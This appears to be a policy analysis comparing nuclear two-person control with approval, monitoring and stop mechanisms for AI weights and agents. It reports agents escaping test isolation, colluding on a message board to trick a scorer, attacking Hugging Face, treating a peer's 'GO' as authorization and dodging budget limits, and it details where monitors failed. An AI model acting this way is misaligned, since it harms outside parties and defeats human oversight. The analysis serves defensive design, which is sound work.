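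Verification also strains the comparison. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that satellites can see missile silos and submarines under construction, but AI work happens indoors, and an inspector cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs. The article concludes that states could not verify an agreement to limit military AI. Remote attestation is meant to show inspectors what code a computer is running, but it is not yet reliable enough to verify such an agreement.

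*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), defends a looser version of the analogy that doesn't depend on AI resembling a nuclear weapon. It draws a warning from the Cold War that unrestrained competition spreads unsafe technology. It also argues that shared norms, communities of experts and reciprocal steps between rivals helped reduce nuclear risks and could do the same for AI.

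Both sides mainly argue about relations between states. A company that wants two people to approve each copy of its weights needs no treaty or satellite, because it can inspect its own systems. The verification objection is therefore weak against two-person control inside a company, but serious for keys shared between rival governments. The objection that AI is general-purpose applies more widely, because it implies that harmless requests will vastly outnumber dangerous ones. How much that matters depends on which actions require approval.

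### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. Its entries are rough judgements, especially for AI companies, which publish little about how often anyone asks for approval.

| Case | What the rule guards | How often holders must consent | Time to decide | Independence of the holders | If consent is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | A physical weapon | Almost never | Minutes | Separate crews with the same training and command | No launch |
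| Full copy of the weights | A file that anyone with access can duplicate | Rarely | Hours or days | Usually colleagues who share a login system | No copy |
| Starting a model with outside keys | An encrypted file | At each restart | Hours, or seconds if automated | High if no one government controls enough holders | The model stays off |
| An agent's payment or command | An action | Potentially thousands of times a day | Seconds or minutes | Low if one model checks another | The agent waits or tries another way |
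| A face match under the EU's AI Act | A decision about a person | For each match the organization acts on | The Act sets no limit | Unclear, because the Act does not define "separately" | No action based on the match |

The comparison with nuclear weapons holds best for moving or exporting a full copy of the weights, changing the keys that protect them, and releasing a model. People approving these actions work under conditions similar to those that help a launch crew. A company does these things rarely enough for approvers to spend an hour on each request, and waiting a day usually does little harm. The actions are also easy to recognize. A transfer of several terabytes looks nothing like a researcher's normal work, and a written plan can specify where the copy should go and why.

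Publishing a model's weights is the closest match to a launch because nobody can recall them. Releasing a model through the company's own servers is easier to reverse, so it may need fewer approvals. A planned key change can wait for approval, but a company that discovers a thief has one of its keys must cancel that key immediately. One person should be able to cancel a key, but issuing a new one should take two people.

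An AI company can also improve on the nuclear model, in which the president alone decides on a launch because there may be only minutes to respond. Exporting weights is rarely that urgent, so the company can require a second person's consent both to the decision and to carrying it out.

### Why losing a copy differs from losing a warhead

In 2007, six nuclear warheads left Minot Air Force Base and nobody noticed for more than 36 hours, but the Air Force recovered all of them. If a disk containing a model's weights went missing for that long, recovering it would do little to show that the weights were still secure, because someone could have copied them in the meantime.

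A thief may also steal weights without removing anything. An inventory would reveal a missing warhead, but a company that counts its copies of a model will still find them all after someone has made another. Nuclear guards may be able to stop a stolen warhead at the gate or even recover it later. The last chance to stop a theft of weights is usually the limit on outgoing data, after which the leak is as irreversible as a detonation.

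### How many approvers the agents would need

AI agents often finish a piece of work before a person could read a request to approve it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing an Anthropic study, reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time without human intervention. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A nuclear launch crew also has only minutes to act, but it waits for an order that may never come, while someone approving agents' actions could receive a new request as soon as they answered the last.

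Figures from Anthropic allow a rough estimate of the workload. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or about one per agent every 80 seconds.

The rest of the calculation is hypothetical. It assumes that every gated request takes two people three minutes each, that approvers work eight hours a day without breaks or other duties, and that only requests made during those eight hours count.

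| What requires two approvals | Requests in eight hours | Approver hours | Full-time approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | About 10.8 million | About 1.1 million | About 134,000 |
| One request per agent | 30,000 | 3,000 | 375 |
| One in a hundred of those requests | 300 | 30 | About 4 |

Approving every decision is impractical. Approving even one request per agent would occupy 375 people, or three times as many to cover all 24 hours. Requiring approval for one request in a hundred is much more realistic.

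However, four approvers would each have to judge 150 requests a day. In Anthropic's test of approval fatigue, people caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. If no approver handled more than 20 requests a day, the same 300 requests would require 30 approvers. Three minutes is also far too short to review a complicated program.

Someone still has to choose which request in a hundred needs approval. A fixed list of actions is predictable but covers only the dangers its authors foresaw. An AI classifier might recognize other dangers, but the approvers would never see the ones it missed. Using AI to summarize requests would save time, though both approvers would then depend on the same summary.

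*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a similar problem in nuclear warning. In 1979, a training tape loaded by mistake into a US command computer caused a false alarm. The tape would have looked like a real attack to a system with only the sensor data, so someone had to check other information to recognize the mistake. Approvers likewise need a source of information other than the system requesting their approval.

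At Anthropic, an automated monitor screens every agent action on the platform before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in August. A second system later examines transcripts of what the agents did. Each week it flags about 100,000 for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach people. Having two people spend an hour on each of those cases would fill only two and a half full-time jobs, but they would be reviewing actions the agents had already taken.

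Companies also have a commercial reason to require fewer approvals. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* relates Anthropic's code-review bottleneck to Amdahl's law, by which the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. If human approval took a tenth of a project's time and everything else became instantaneous, the project would be only ten times faster. A company that dropped the approval step could go faster still, so competition will tend to weaken approval rules unless competitors face them too.

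### Harm that comes in small steps

A nuclear launch is a single act with a fixed procedure, so the officers know what they are agreeing to. An AI agent can cause a serious loss through several requests that each look routine. If a company requires two approvals for any payment of $5,000 or more, an agent misled by an attacker could pay a fake supplier $4,000 ten times without any approval. Software can prevent this by applying the limit to the total paid to each supplier.

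Many harmful plans are hard to recognize from their individual steps. A thief and an engineer repairing a server may both need to read a configuration file, obtain a password and open a network connection. Several agents can also divide the steps among themselves, so that no single agent's record shows the whole plan.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents did divide up an attack in this way. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws when some of the agents escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page technical account on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety organization, published a 91-page analysis the same day.

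OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but found flaws in a shared internal service that let them message one another and reach the internet. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

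None of these harmful acts had to pass an approval step. OpenAI was not running its products' automated reviewer or its monitors for models' reasoning on these tests. Even a rule requiring two people to approve internet access would have had little effect on its own, because the agents exploited a connection that the internal service already had for a legitimate purpose instead of asking for access. Multi-party authorization protects only against actions that must pass through it.

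People had a chance to intervene before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused the shared service to fail, and OpenAI opened a security investigation. The company repaired the service and resumed the tests, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs.

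The decision to resume the tests would have suited multi-party authorization well, because it was easy to recognize and could probably have waited a day. A second approver from the team that saw the activity in May might have asked whether anyone had dealt with it, but one from the group handling the July failure would probably have known no more than the first approver.

The agents also asked one another for permission. One agent noted that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized and held off. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization and went ahead. In a different exchange, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to request access and asked the others to consent or veto, and one of them rejected the idea.

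These exchanges support letting an AI reviewer refuse an action, but not letting it give final approval. Most of the agents ran on the same model and read the same messages, and none had authority to approve an attack. A verifier that checked for human signatures would have rejected the "GO" if the agent could not bypass it.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight. METR and Redwood did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope of their investigation.

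A gate can also fail when no one tries to get around it. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers affected about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, according to The Next Web. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging for the contractors' platforms. Companies should regularly send harmless test requests along every route and confirm that the gate stops them.

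### Approving permissions instead of single acts

To reduce the number of approvals, two people could approve what a group of agents may do and let software enforce the limits. A permission could specify which files the agents can read, which outside systems they can contact, how much they can spend and when the permission expires.

If each permission covered 100 agents for a week, the 30,000 agents in the earlier calculation would need 300 permissions a week. Two approvers could each spend half an hour on every request, which would take 300 hours a week in total, or seven and a half full-time jobs. They would have ten times as long for each request as in the earlier calculation, and they would see the purpose of the work rather than an isolated command.

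Anthropic has written practices for organizations that test its models with reduced safeguards, and approvers could use them as a checklist. Testers should verify before each evaluation that the environment is isolated, confirm that the tasks can be solved, and tell the model which targets and actions are allowed. These steps might have prevented the three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July, in which a misconfigured external test environment had left internet access open.

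The checklist would have helped OpenAI less with isolation, because the company had tested its environment and did not know about some of the flaws the agents exploited. But checking whether the tasks could be solved might have helped. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Broad permissions bring back the original problem. If two people approve "any action needed to finish the project", the agents can do nearly anything without asking again.

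### Limits, delays and samples

Limits on money or data restrict the damage when approvers make a mistake or an agent bypasses them. These limits should apply to a whole group of agents as well as to each agent. If each of 30,000 agents can spend $100 a day without approval, together they can spend $3 million a day. Agents can also get around individual limits. In the July incident, according to Greenblatt, the agent that started the message board passed its work to another agent with the same task but a larger budget.

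Limits on outbound data are less useful when a small amount of data can do great harm. A stolen password is only a few characters long, so an agent could send it out under almost any practical limit. Companies therefore also need to restrict which outside systems an agent can contact. Anthropic, for example, now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

Delays work best for rare acts such as exporting weights or changing the list of approvers. The 24-hour delay RAND suggests may be enough for those, but not for activity that nobody is watching. OpenAI took 11 days to detect the renewed activity, from the return of the message board on 8 July to a security alert on 19 July.

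Sampling means checking a selection of actions after they happen. If reviewers check a random 1% of actions, they have a 1% chance of seeing a given harmful act. If the harm takes 100 separate acts, they have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one. They still have to recognize it as harmful, which is harder when each step looks innocent. Sampling can therefore help against repeated misconduct, but it is a very poor defence against a single theft of the weights.

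Anthropic had generally checked its evaluations by automatically reviewing a sample of transcripts. Goryachev, a commentator on AI agent security, notes that the company found the three incidents it reported in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later scanned about 481 million and found one more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that this incident happened in January but wasn't found until August. Software had flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, far too many for people to read.

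Human review of flagged cases can also fail. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use too long. Reviewers may be more careful if they must give reasons for dismissing a serious flag, and a second person could check a sample of those dismissals.

### Letting one person stop what several must start

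Some harmful actions will get past every approval rule, so a company also needs a quick way to stop them. Just as one launch centre can block a launch, a company could let any one person on duty stop a group of agents. Restarting the group would take two people, at least one of whom should come from outside the team whose work was stopped.

OpenAI has moved in this direction by setting clearer rules for who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the agents' activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

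Thirty minutes is still a long time for agents. At the average rate in Anthropic's figures, 700 agents would make nearly 16,000 decisions in half an hour. When the danger is clear, software should therefore stop the agents without waiting for a person. In its internal cyber evaluations, Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's eventual goal is to shut down severe cases automatically.

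People may also be better at interrupting agents than at approving each step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong, but they may also be giving the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

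The power to stop can be misused too. Someone who has taken over one employee's account might repeatedly halt the agents that repair security flaws. Staff may also hesitate to stop agents if a false alarm wastes a day of expensive computing. A company can reduce both problems by limiting each stop to the affected group of agents, protecting staff who raise honest false alarms, and keeping two people available at all times to review a stop and restart the work.
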